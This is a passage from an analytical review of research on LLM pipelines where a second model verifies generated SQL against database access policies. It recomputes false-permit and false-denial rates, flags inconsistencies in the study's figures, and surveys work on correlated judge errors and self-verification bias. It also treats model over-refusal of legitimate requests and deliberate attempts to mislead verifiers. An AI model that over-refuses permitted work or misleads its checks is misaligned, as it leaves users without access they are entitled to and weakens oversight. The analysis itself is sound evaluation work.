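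Changing the verifier paired with a given generator moves F1 by 0.168 to 0.222, while changing the generator paired with a given verifier moves it by at most 0.042. All 16 pipelines with GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek as verifier beat the generator's single-step score, but only 6 of the 16 with LLaMA or Mistral do. GPT-4o-mini makes better access decisions alone than when LLaMA or Mistral checks its queries.

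The two good verifiers also have the best single-step scores of the four models. This suggests that a pipeline needs a verifier that is already good at access decisions, though with so few models it could be a coincidence. The verifier doesn't have to be a commercial model, since the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matches GPT-4o-mini on BIRD.

Averaged over the four generators on Spider, the verifiers differ mainly in precision:

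| Verifier | Refusal precision | Refusal recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Mistral | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The paper's appendix describes LLaMA and Mistral as more conservative verifiers than DeepSeek, "resulting in lower recall but fewer false permissions". For refusals, this is contradictory, because lower recall means more false permits. In the tables, LLaMA and Mistral have slightly higher average recall than DeepSeek and much lower precision. The main text correctly describes the two as refusing more often and blocking some legitimate queries.

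LLaMA and Mistral may judge queries better than these scores suggest. Unclear verdicts count as refusals, so a small model that often produces them would also have high recall and low precision. The paper doesn't report how many refusals came from unclear verdicts.

### Models that check their own queries

When a model checks its own queries, the comparison no longer depends on a stronger verifier, because the same model makes the access decision in both designs. On Spider, F1 rises by 0.080 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.062 for Mistral and 0.017 for DeepSeek, and falls by 0.057 for LLaMA. On BIRD, F1 rises for all four models, by 0.038 to 0.151. With worked examples in the prompt, F1 rises in only three of the eight comparisons.

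LLaMA goes from refusing 58% of forbidden requests with a precision of 0.935 to refusing 93% with a precision of 0.508. Mistral reaches an F1 score of 0.661 with a precision of 0.504. If half the requests are forbidden, refusing every request gives an F1 score of 0.667, slightly higher than Mistral's score and LLaMA's second result.

The paper doesn't report what share of the requests in its test sets were forbidden, but for Spider the share can be at most about 51%. If it were higher, Mistral's precision and recall would imply that it wrongly refused more legitimate requests than there were. Mistral's odd few-shot result suggests that the share could be below a third.

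The next table therefore covers three shares. It gives each model's balanced accuracy on Spider, first in a single step and then when the model checks its own queries. Refusing everything always scores 0.50 on this measure.

| Forbidden share | F1 from refusing everything | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | LLaMA | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
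| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.51 |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek gain from checking at every share of forbidden requests, although DeepSeek's gain is small. Mistral gains only when few requests are forbidden. LLaMA never gains, and when half the requests are forbidden, it barely distinguishes them from legitimate ones. The evidence that checking by itself helps a model therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o-mini, with some support from DeepSeek, especially on BIRD.

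### What else changes with the second model

Even GPT-4o-mini's gain may not come from checking as such, because the two designs differ in several other ways:

- **The prompt.** The verifier's instructions are only about access control, while the single-step prompt also asks for SQL.
- **Room to reason.** The single-step model may have had less of it, depending on which of the paper's two prompts the researchers used.
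- **The input.** The verifier reads a finished query instead of a question, which probably also brings its task closer to how the benchmark assigns its labels.
- **The number of calls.** The pipeline calls a model twice. The study doesn't test what a second call would add if it simply repeated the single-step decision.

The test on OrgAccess has a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini performed both steps, and its average F1 over the three classes rose from 0.288 to 0.379 on easy requests, from 0.230 to 0.291 on medium ones and from 0.195 to 0.253 on hard ones. But the second step also added fixed rules for when to allow a request fully, allow it partly or reject it. Klisura and colleagues say the single-step version had no explicit rule enforcement. The model might have done just as well in one step with the same rules in its prompt.

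### When two models make the same mistakes

People often justify a second check by multiplying error rates. If two models each miss 20% of forbidden requests and their errors are independent, both should miss only 4% of them. This calculation applies when both models make an access decision, as when a verifier re-examines requests that the first model permitted.

Suppose there are 1,000 forbidden requests. In 800 of them the violation is obvious, and each model misses 5%. The other 200 are tricky, perhaps because they touch a single closed column in an otherwise open table, and each model misses 80%. Each model then misses 40 obvious requests and 160 tricky ones, or 20% overall. Both models miss about 2 of the same obvious requests (800 × 0.05 × 0.05) and 128 of the same tricky ones (200 × 0.8 × 0.8). That makes 130 false permits, more than three times the 40 we would get by multiplying the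 overall miss rates (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). The total is higher because the same requests are hard for both models, even though neither model influences the other.

For error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both models get wrong is

**p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).**

Independence means ρ = 0, but in the example ρ is 0.56. In the calculations described earlier, Han assumed a correlation for a chain of checks, while other researchers have measured correlations between language models on other tasks.

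*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The usual formula treats k judges with an average error correlation of ρ as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which gives 2.18 here. At that correlation, two models that each miss 20% of forbidden requests would miss about 10% in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in developer, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

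Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies. The measure doesn't carry over directly to access decisions because they have only two outcomes, so two models that are both wrong always agree. But the results suggest that as models become more capable, they misunderstand things in more similar ways.

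In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which programs written by different people for the same task failed together far more often than expected if their failures were independent. Later work traced some of these shared failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. An ambiguous access policy could mislead a generator and a verifier in the same way, however different the models are.

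Using different models still helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested code from twelve models and combined the outputs of several programs for the same problem. Groups of three or five programs from different models achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would bring, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

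Correlation also helps users by reducing the number of legitimate requests that are blocked. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and either can block a request, independent errors would block 9.75% of them. With a correlation of 0.39, the models would block about 8%, because they would more often refuse the same requests. So an organisation that adds a check on permits and assumes independent errors will get more false permits and fewer false denials than it expects.

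None of these studies measured access decisions. Shared errors are also less of a problem in Klisura and colleagues' pipeline, because its generator is not given the policy and so makes no access decision for the verifier to agree with. The swap results fit this, since the verifiers did not consistently let through more forbidden requests when they checked their own queries. On Spider, DeepSeek and Mistral had their highest zero-shot recall on their own queries, while LLaMA had its lowest.

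### When checking is easier than answering

Checking its own answers helps a model only if the check can reveal mistakes it would otherwise repeat. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine tasks, measuring how much more often accepted answers were correct than the original answers. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of other families. They more readily accepted mistakes from models whose answers were similar to their own.

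Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may be why DeepSeek gained little from checking its own queries on Spider, although it gained 0.093 on BIRD.

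The gain also depends on the task. Checks helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and least with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Comparing a query's columns with a list of permissions seems more like Sudoku than like a question of fact. But a check that is trivial for a program can still be hard for a small language model, as LLaMA's scores show.

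*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated a general tendency to accept answers from a model's bias towards its own. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how plausible each generator's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A verifier that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

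The results of self-checking are not all negative, and they vary between models:

- *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models typically did better as verifiers than as solvers, even with their own answers. But the verifier there picked the best of several candidates, which is a different task from accepting or rejecting a single one.
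- In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check indicated an error, it was right 93% of the time, but many errors went undetected. In the terms used here, this is high precision with low recall, the opposite of LLaMA and Mistral as verifiers.
- *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5 caught errors in its own mathematics more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in its own. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't find the errors in the stronger models' answers.

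It is hard to tell whether a different model helps because it is different or because it is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, but this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found. The much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Opus, so being different was not enough. These results are tentative because Song had to exclude one set of reviews of uncertain origin and has no raw outputs for the rest of the same-model reviews.

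### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most of these explanations could be tested on the data Klisura and colleagues already have. Each generator would write its queries once, and every verifier would judge the same saved queries. Every model would also be tested in each of the set-ups below, with the same policy, schema and reasoning allowance, and would give its verdict in the same format.

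| Set-up | Compare with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide and write the query in one step | – | the baseline |
| 2. Make the single-step decision twice, and refuse if either reply refuses | 1 | the effect of a second call |
| 3. Decide from the question without writing SQL | 1 | the effect of doing only one job |
| 4. Check one's own saved query, with the question still in the prompt | 3 | the effect of having a concrete query |
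| 5. Check the other models' saved queries | 4 | the effect of a different generator |
| 6. Check the benchmark's reference query | 4 and 5 | the errors that come from the generators' queries |

Almheiri and colleagues' trained models made better decisions when they didn't also have to answer, which gives a hint about the third set-up. In the fifth set-up, a generator's queries might be easier to judge whichever verifier checks them. Jin and colleagues' statistical adjustment, which compares all generators with all verifiers, could separate this effect from a model's bias towards its own queries. The deterministic policy engine could also judge the same saved queries.

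The researchers would need to publish the share of forbidden requests, both error rates and the number of unreadable verdicts. They should also record each model's single-step decision on every request, to show how often two models permit the same forbidden request. Having four verifiers each check four generators' answers to 1,000 sampled questions would take 16,000 calls per dataset, which is few enough to repeat the test with current models.

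## What checking costs in legitimate access

Klisura and colleagues report refusal precision and recall for every set-up they tested, but not the share of legitimate requests that each one blocked. That share can be calculated from precision and recall by assuming how many requests the policy forbids. The false-denial rates below were calculated this way.

### Blocked requests on Spider and BIRD

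With a zero-shot prompt on Spider, GPT-4o-mini has a single-step precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.708. If the policy forbids half of the requests, as in the fine-tuning data, the model wrongly refuses 0.708 × 0.088 / 0.912 = 6.8% of legitimate requests. The pipeline has a precision of 0.893 and a recall of 0.862, so under the same assumption it wrongly refuses 0.862 × 0.107 / 0.893 = 10.3%.

| Spider, half of requests forbidden | False permits, single-step | False permits, pipeline | False denials, single-step | False denials, pipeline |
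|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 29.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 17.2% | 13.6% | 16.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, zero-shot | 8.1% | 13.2% | 29.2% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot | 42.1% | 32.2% | 3.6% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 42.3% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, few-shot | 43.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 43.9% | 15.8% | 31.3% | 8.4% |
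| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 40.3% | 26.0% | over 100% | 32.5% |

In 1,000 requests, GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot pipeline would let through 77 fewer forbidden requests than the single-step design and block about 17 more legitimate ones. The tradeoff is much worse for few-shot LLaMA, with about 30 fewer false permits and 43 more false denials.

The impossible figure for few-shot Mistral, discussed earlier, suggests that the policy may forbid a third of the Spider requests or fewer. If it forbids a third, every false-denial rate in the table halves, and GPT-4o-mini's increase between the two designs would be from 3.4% to 5.2%. Changing the share multiplies both designs' rates by the same factor, so the pipeline blocks more legitimate requests in five of the eight Spider comparisons whatever the share is.

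On BIRD, fewer than half of the requests must have been forbidden. When LLaMA verified DeepSeek's zero-shot queries, its refusals had a precision of 0.481 and a recall of 0.948. If half of the requests had been forbidden, these figures would mean that it wrongly refused 102% of the legitimate ones, which is impossible. The next table assumes that 38% were forbidden, an estimate from the policy-length test described below.

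| BIRD, 38% of requests forbidden | False permits, single-step | False permits, pipeline | False denials, single-step | False denials, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 23.8% | 5.3% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 27.4% | 37.7% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, zero-shot | 6.4% | 5.2% | 32.8% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot | 15.4% | 26.7% | 47.9% | 21.2% |
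| LLaMA 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 17.0% | 7.3% | 48.7% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, few-shot | 17.0% | 15.5% | 45.1% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 38.7% | 13.1% | 37.3% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 55.5% | 40.3% | 28.2% | 5.8% |

Here the pipeline blocks fewer legitimate requests in all eight comparisons, and in six it also produces fewer false permits. The single-step models had more room to improve, since most refused a quarter to a half of legitimate requests. The zero-shot pipeline still blocks about one legitimate request in six, which would be a lot in an office.

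The lower share also reduces the estimates for the fine-tuned models. With a share of one half, the tuned Mistral and LLaMA models appeared to refuse about 60% of legitimate BIRD requests. With a share of 38%, the estimates fall to 39% and 35%, close to the over-refusal of Fei and colleagues' tuned models on their own version of BIRD.

### Long policies and the leakage column

In the policy-length test on BIRD described earlier, short policies averaged about 2,700 characters, medium ones about 8,000 and long ones about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report "leakage", which they define as the false-permit rate.

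| BIRD policies | F1, single-step | F1, pipeline | "Leakage", single-step | "Leakage", pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.809 | 0.904 | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 0.711 | 0.787 | 22.8% | 17.3% |
| Long | 0.630 | 0.690 | 19.2% | 33.0% |

The pipeline has the higher F1 at every policy length. Klisura and colleagues suggest that detailed policies overwhelm the verifier and raise its leakage, but the 33.0% leakage on long policies contradicts the refusal recall of 0.974.

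The column makes sense as something else: false positives divided by all queries. This can be checked with the published precision and recall.

1. Let *s* be the share of queries in the positive class, whichever class that is. Correct positives then make up *sR* of all queries.
2. For each correct positive there are (1 − P)/P false ones, so false positives make up *sR*(1 − P)/P of all queries.
3. If the leakage column L contains this number, then **s = L × P / (R × (1 − P))**.

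For the pipeline on long policies, this gives 0.330 × 0.534 / (0.974 × 0.466) = 0.388. The other rows give:

| BIRD policies | Implied share, from the single-step row | Implied share, from the pipeline row |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.364 | 0.365 |
| Medium | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Long | 0.389 | 0.388 |

Both designs received the same requests, so the two columns should match if the formula is right. They agree to within 0.001 at all three lengths even though the underlying scores are very different, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

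What the column measures now depends on which decision is the positive class. If precision and recall describe refusals, as Klisura and colleagues say, a false positive is a legitimate request that the system refused. The column then counts wrongful refusals, and the forbidden share is 36% to 39%. Dividing by the legitimate requests instead of all queries gives these rates:

| BIRD policies | False permits, single-step | False permits, pipeline | False denials, single-step | False denials, pipeline |
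|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8% | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Medium | 12% | 6% | 37% | 28% |
| Long | 31% | 3% | 31% | 54% |

If precision and recall describe refusals, the verifier would catch nearly every forbidden request under long policies but also block more than half of the legitimate ones. If they describe permits, the false-permit and false-denial columns swap, and the same verifier would let through 54% of forbidden requests and block only 3% of legitimate ones. An organisation with long policies would draw opposite conclusions from the two readings.

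The scores seem more likely to describe refusals. Klisura and colleagues introduce them as metrics for refusal behaviour. They also say that LLaMA and Mistral refuse more often as verifiers, which fits those models' high recall and low precision only if the scores describe refusals. Elsewhere they call forbidden requests that a model allows "false-positive permits". Someone who thinks of leaks as false positives could easily mislabel wrongful refusals as "leakage" in a table where refusal is the positive class.

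The form of the policy also suggests that the verifier will tend to err toward refusal, because it has to find a grant for each column the query reads. If it overlooks one of these grants in a long list, it refuses even when the user has permission. It could still wrongly allow access, for instance by reading another user's grant as this user's.

The implied forbidden shares don't rule out either reading. One of the four roles can read everything, so if questions are spread evenly over the roles, the policy can't forbid more than 75% of requests. The policy would deny the other three roles about half of their requests under the refusal reading and more than 80% under the permit reading.

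The published version repeats the preprint's figures and its definition of leakage, so it doesn't settle the matter. Either the line of evaluation code that sets the positive class or a count of permits and refusals for each label would settle it.

Even then, the fine-tuned Mistral's row wouldn't follow the formula, since it implies shares of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.69. GPT-4o-mini's few-shot single-step precision is 0.842 in the main BIRD results but at most 0.723 at any policy length in the length test. Precision over a whole set can't be higher than in every part of it, so the length test must have used different requests or a different run. The 38% used above for the main BIRD results is therefore also an assumption.

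### Correct answers to permitted requests

A permitted request is only useful if the query returns the right answer. The table shows the execution accuracy that Klisura and colleagues report for correctly permitted requests, with the fine-tuned models in the last two rows.

| Model and prompt | Spider, single-step | Spider, pipeline | BIRD, single-step | BIRD, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 41.7% | 67.6% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
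| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 60.9% | 73.3% | 30.5% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, zero-shot | 57.1% | 66.5% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot | 49.6% | 56.4% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 25.2% | 33.3% | 10.8% | 15.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, few-shot | 53.1% | 61.2% | 21.8% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 8.9% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 19.3% | 31.1% | 9.6% | 12.3% |
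| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 68.6% | – | 25.5% | – |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 75.6% | – | 34.2% | – |

The pipeline scores higher in every row, and Klisura and colleagues say that the verification step helps filter out invalid SQL. But this verifier can't improve a query, because it returns only ALLOWED or DENIED. The user gets either the generator's query unchanged or nothing.

Withholding queries can still raise the average if the verifier blocks more wrong queries than right ones, since the score leaves out blocked requests. This effect is too small to explain the 67.6% accuracy that the pipeline reached in GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot run on Spider. Suppose the generator had written correct queries for 41.7% of legitimate requests, the same as the single-step score. If the verifier had withheld queries for 10.3% of all legitimate requests, and every withheld query was wrong, accuracy would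 have risen only to 0.417 / 0.897 = 46.5%.

Most of the gain must therefore come from better queries, which fits the earlier argument for leaving the policy out of the generator's prompt.

A generator that ignores the policy will also write queries that would count as correct if access were unrestricted, but that the database rejects because the user isn't allowed to run them. Fei and colleagues call such a query an "RBAC-rejected success". The execution accuracy above doesn't show how often this happens.

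One can estimate how many legitimate users get a correct answer by multiplying execution accuracy by the share of legitimate requests that the system permits. The result is similar to Fei and colleagues' Safe-EX.

| System | Spider, half forbidden | BIRD, 38% forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot, single-step | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot, pipeline | 61% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot, single-step | 51% | 28% |
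| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot, pipeline | 47% | 35% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 56% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 71% | 21% |

On Spider, the few-shot pipeline has the higher execution accuracy but answers fewer legitimate users correctly, because it refuses so many of them. This reverses if the policy forbids less than about 42% of requests. The fine-tuned Mistral serves the most users on Spider, which supports Klisura and colleagues' view that fine-tuning balances safety and utility better. On BIRD, whose databases were not in Mistral's training data, the few-shot pipeline does much better.

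### Full and partial access in OrgAccess

A refusal in these database tests is all or nothing. OrgAccess also allows partial access.

In Klisura and colleagues' two-step version, GPT-4o-mini first writes an access plan that lists the relevant permissions and conditions, then checks the plan against fixed rules. Full access requires every permission. Partial access requires all the core conditions, and only the permissions on collaboration or location may be partly met. The model rejects all other requests.

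| Requests | Full-access F1, single-step | Full-access F1, two-step | Partial-access F1, single-step | Partial-access F1, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.295 | 0.431 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
| Medium | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.165 |
| Hard | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.039 | 0.063 |

An F1 of zero means that the single-step model didn't correctly grant full access to any medium or hard request. The two-step version does so for some of them, and its partial-access F1 on easy requests is about four times as high. In this case, the second step makes the system less restrictive.

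The scores are still very low. An F1 of 0.090 means precision, recall, or both are below 10%. The model still denies full access to most people who should have it, or most of its full grants are wrong, or both. Without precision and recall for each class, it isn't possible to say how many legitimate users gained access. Some of the gain may also come from the fixed rules.

### Weighing a false permit against a false denial

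Whether a system should accept more false denials to prevent leaks depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is forbidden, C_FP the cost of a false permit and C_FD the cost of a false denial. Permitting the request has an expected cost of *p* × C_FP, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FD. Refusing is cheaper, or at least no more expensive, when

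**p ≥ C_FD / (C_FP + C_FD).**

If a false permit and a false refusal are equally harmful, the threshold for refusing is 0.50. If a false permit is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.091, so the system should refuse even some requests that are probably legitimate. If it is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is 0.048.

Klisura and colleagues' verifier can't apply this rule, because it gives a verdict without a probability. One possible remedy is to put the costs in its prompt. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, using code review, where a model decides whether to accept a change to a program. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reviewed 720 proposed changes to Python projects. Half of the changes had failed an automated test.

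The reviewers estimated each change's probability of failure and then accepted or rejected it. Only the stated costs and the matching threshold differed between prompts, going from equal costs to ten to one. The estimates should have stayed the same because the evidence did, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs, although for three of the four reviewers the shift was clearly larger than when they received the same prompt twice. In a controlled comparison, three reviewers reported a lower average risk when the prompt said that accepting a bad change was more costly, which made them more likely to accept one.

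The reviewers' own decisions were worse than rejecting everything. Each task had one good and one bad change, so rejecting both carried a penalty of 1 per task, while the reviewers' decisions carried penalties of 1.37 to 3.74. When Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities from the prompt that weighted both errors equally and applied the ten-to-one threshold in code, the penalty fell to between 1.00 and 1.13.

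Another test used a modular design. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing any costs, another model supplied a separate risk score, and a program combined the two and applied the threshold. At equal costs, this design accepted 58% to 68% of changes and cost less than rejecting everything. At a cost ratio of ten to one, it accepted none. Taking the costs out of the prompt made the decisions more consistent, but the risk estimates weren't accurate enough to justify accepting any changes at that ratio.

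The study tested code review, so its result may not carry over to access control. It also changed the costs and the threshold together, so either could have caused the shift. Still, an organisation that wants a stricter verifier would do better to ask it for a probability and set the threshold in code than to tell it how bad a leak would be.

The same costs can help choose between the two designs. Let subscript 1 stand for the single-step design and 2 for the pipeline. If the pipeline catches more forbidden requests but blocks more legitimate ones, it is the cheaper design when

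**C_FP / C_FD > [R₂(1 − P₂)/P₂ − R₁(1 − P₁)/P₁] / (R₂ − R₁).**

The forbidden share cancels out, so this comparison doesn't depend on the earlier assumptions. If the pipeline instead blocks fewer legitimate requests but catches fewer forbidden ones, the inequality reverses. Eight of the 16 comparisons involve such a trade-off, and in the other eight the pipeline reduces both errors.

| Comparison | The pipeline is cheaper if a false permit costs |
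|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot, Spider | more than 0.23 false denials |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, zero-shot, Spider | more than 0.32 false denials |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot, Spider | more than 0.84 false denials |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, few-shot, Spider | more than 1.5 false denials |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot, Spider | more than 5.6 false denials |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, zero-shot, Spider | less than 3.8 false denials |
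| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot, BIRD | less than 3.8 false denials |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot, BIRD | less than 0.30 false denials |

For GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot run on Spider, the pipeline is worth its extra false denials unless blocking a legitimate request is more than four times as bad as a leak. Few organisations would judge a blocked request to be that much worse. For long policies, the answer depends on whether the scores in the unresolved column describe refusals or permits. If they describe refusals, the pipeline is better when a false permit is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false denial, but if they describe permits, it is better only when a false denial is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false permit.

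A pipeline can cause less harm than the single-step design and still cause more than refusing every request. With half of the Spider requests forbidden, GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot pipeline causes less harm than refusing everything only if a false permit is less than 6.5 times as harmful as a false denial. For the single-step design, the limit is 3.2 times. On BIRD, with 38% of requests forbidden, the limits are about 26 times for the pipeline and 5 for the single-step design. Where a leak is worse than that, as it may be with medical records, refusing every request would cause less harm than letting the model decide.

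### Time and tokens

Klisura and colleagues don't report how much time or how many tokens the pipeline uses. But it calls a model twice for every request, and the second call can't start until the first has finished, so users wait longer even when the verifier approves their request.

The number of input tokens needn't double, because the schema goes to the generator and the policy to the verifier, while a single-step model gets both. A long policy is about 5,700 tokens in either design, at roughly four characters per token. The main addition is probably the verifier's written reasoning.

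As a rough comparison, a generate-then-verify pipeline without retries would make 4,000 calls for the 2,000 requests in the simulation of retrying agents. That is about 46% more than the 2,734 calls made by the agent that checked permissions first, but fewer than the agent that ignored permissions made.

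## How a verifier goes wrong

Klisura and colleagues also examined why individual mistakes happened on Spider and BIRD, which error rates don't show. They describe several recurring patterns but don't count how often each occurred. Some mistakes start with the generator and others with the verifier. A verifier can also read a query correctly and still permit a request it should have refused, because it lacks information about what the user asked.

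### Wrong columns and contradictory replies

A generator may pick the wrong column or invent one. In the earlier mix-up between user_revenue and customer_income, suppose a sales assistant has this permission:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, user_revenue) ON customer TO assistant;
```

The assistant asks for the average customer income, which is in the closed column, but the generator writes:

```
SELECT AVG(user_revenue) FROM customer;
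```

The verifier is right to permit this query, but the system should have refused the request. A verifier from another developer wouldn't help, because only the generator made a mistake.

The effect of an invented column depends on the assistant's permissions. Suppose the generator writes yearly_income, a column that doesn't exist. The verifier in Klisura and colleagues' pipeline doesn't receive the schema, so it can't check whether the column exists. With the column permission above, it finds no grant for yearly_income and should refuse, even if the assistant was allowed to see the real income column. If the assistant had permission for the whole customer table, the verifier would probably permit the query, and the database would return an error.

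The contradictory replies that smaller models sometimes gave in the single-step design look like this:

```
Access Denied.
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employee;
```

When a reply contains both a refusal and an SQL query, Klisura and colleagues take it as a sign that the model recognised the violation but failed to suppress the query. An application that runs any SQL it finds in a reply will run the query despite the refusal. The application can avoid this by discarding everything else in a reply that contains the refusal phrase.

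Such replies also complicate scoring. A scorer that searches for the refusal phrase would count this one as a correct refusal, while one that searches for SQL would count it as a false permit. Klisura and colleagues don't say which method they used, and the choice could affect Mistral's single-step scores.

### Misreading the permissions

The verifier can make mistakes even when the query is exactly what the user asked for. According to Klisura and colleagues, models sometimes permitted queries that used a closed column in an otherwise open table. Suppose the clerk has these permissions:

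```
GRANT SELECT ON department TO clerk;
GRANT SELECT (name, department) ON employee TO clerk;
```

The generator writes:

```
SELECT name FROM employee WHERE salary > 50000;
```

A verifier will permit this query if it checks only whether the clerk can use the employee table, or only the column the query displays. The query should be refused because the second grant does not include salary.

Fei and colleagues tested single-step models on a harder example from a medical database. A user asks which diagnoses go with the most frequent crisis interventions. The answer requires five columns from three tables, and the user's role can read four of those columns. It can't read the fifth, the number of crisis interventions, though it can read the patient reference and the treatment date in the same table. Almost every model broke the policy on this request.

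Models also rejected valid queries. Consider these two:

```
SELECT * FROM employee;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM employee;
```

A verifier that takes every asterisk to mean "all columns" would refuse some queries that the database allows. Suppose a clerk can read only some of a table's columns. The clerk may not run `SELECT *` on the table, because it reads every column. PostgreSQL does let the clerk run `SELECT count(*)`, which only counts rows, because the clerk can read at least one column. The verifier would refuse both queries, and would be wrong about the second.

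Klisura and colleagues suggest that models often match surface features of the query and the policy instead of working out which data the query reads. This would explain both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but they didn't test it directly. A direct test could rename the columns consistently in the schema, the query and the policy. The correct decisions would stay the same, so any change in the verdicts beyond ordinary variation would show that the names had influenced the model.

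The same verifier can also be strict in one run and lenient in another. When DeepSeek checked its own queries on BIRD, it refused 96% of forbidden requests without worked examples but only 40% with them. Mistral, one of the strictest verifiers overall, fell from 94% to 35% when checking DeepSeek's queries. LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini also caught fewer forbidden requests in DeepSeek's run with examples. Because all four verifiers got worse, the examples may have made DeepSeek's queries harder to judge, but the study doesn't investigate this.

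People can also try to mislead a model verifier deliberately, which is a further reason to use fixed rules wherever the policy allows it.

### Between the reasoning and the verdict

A verifier can interpret the permissions correctly and still give the wrong verdict. For example, it might write that a clerk has no access to salary data, then end with "Final Decision: ALLOWED".

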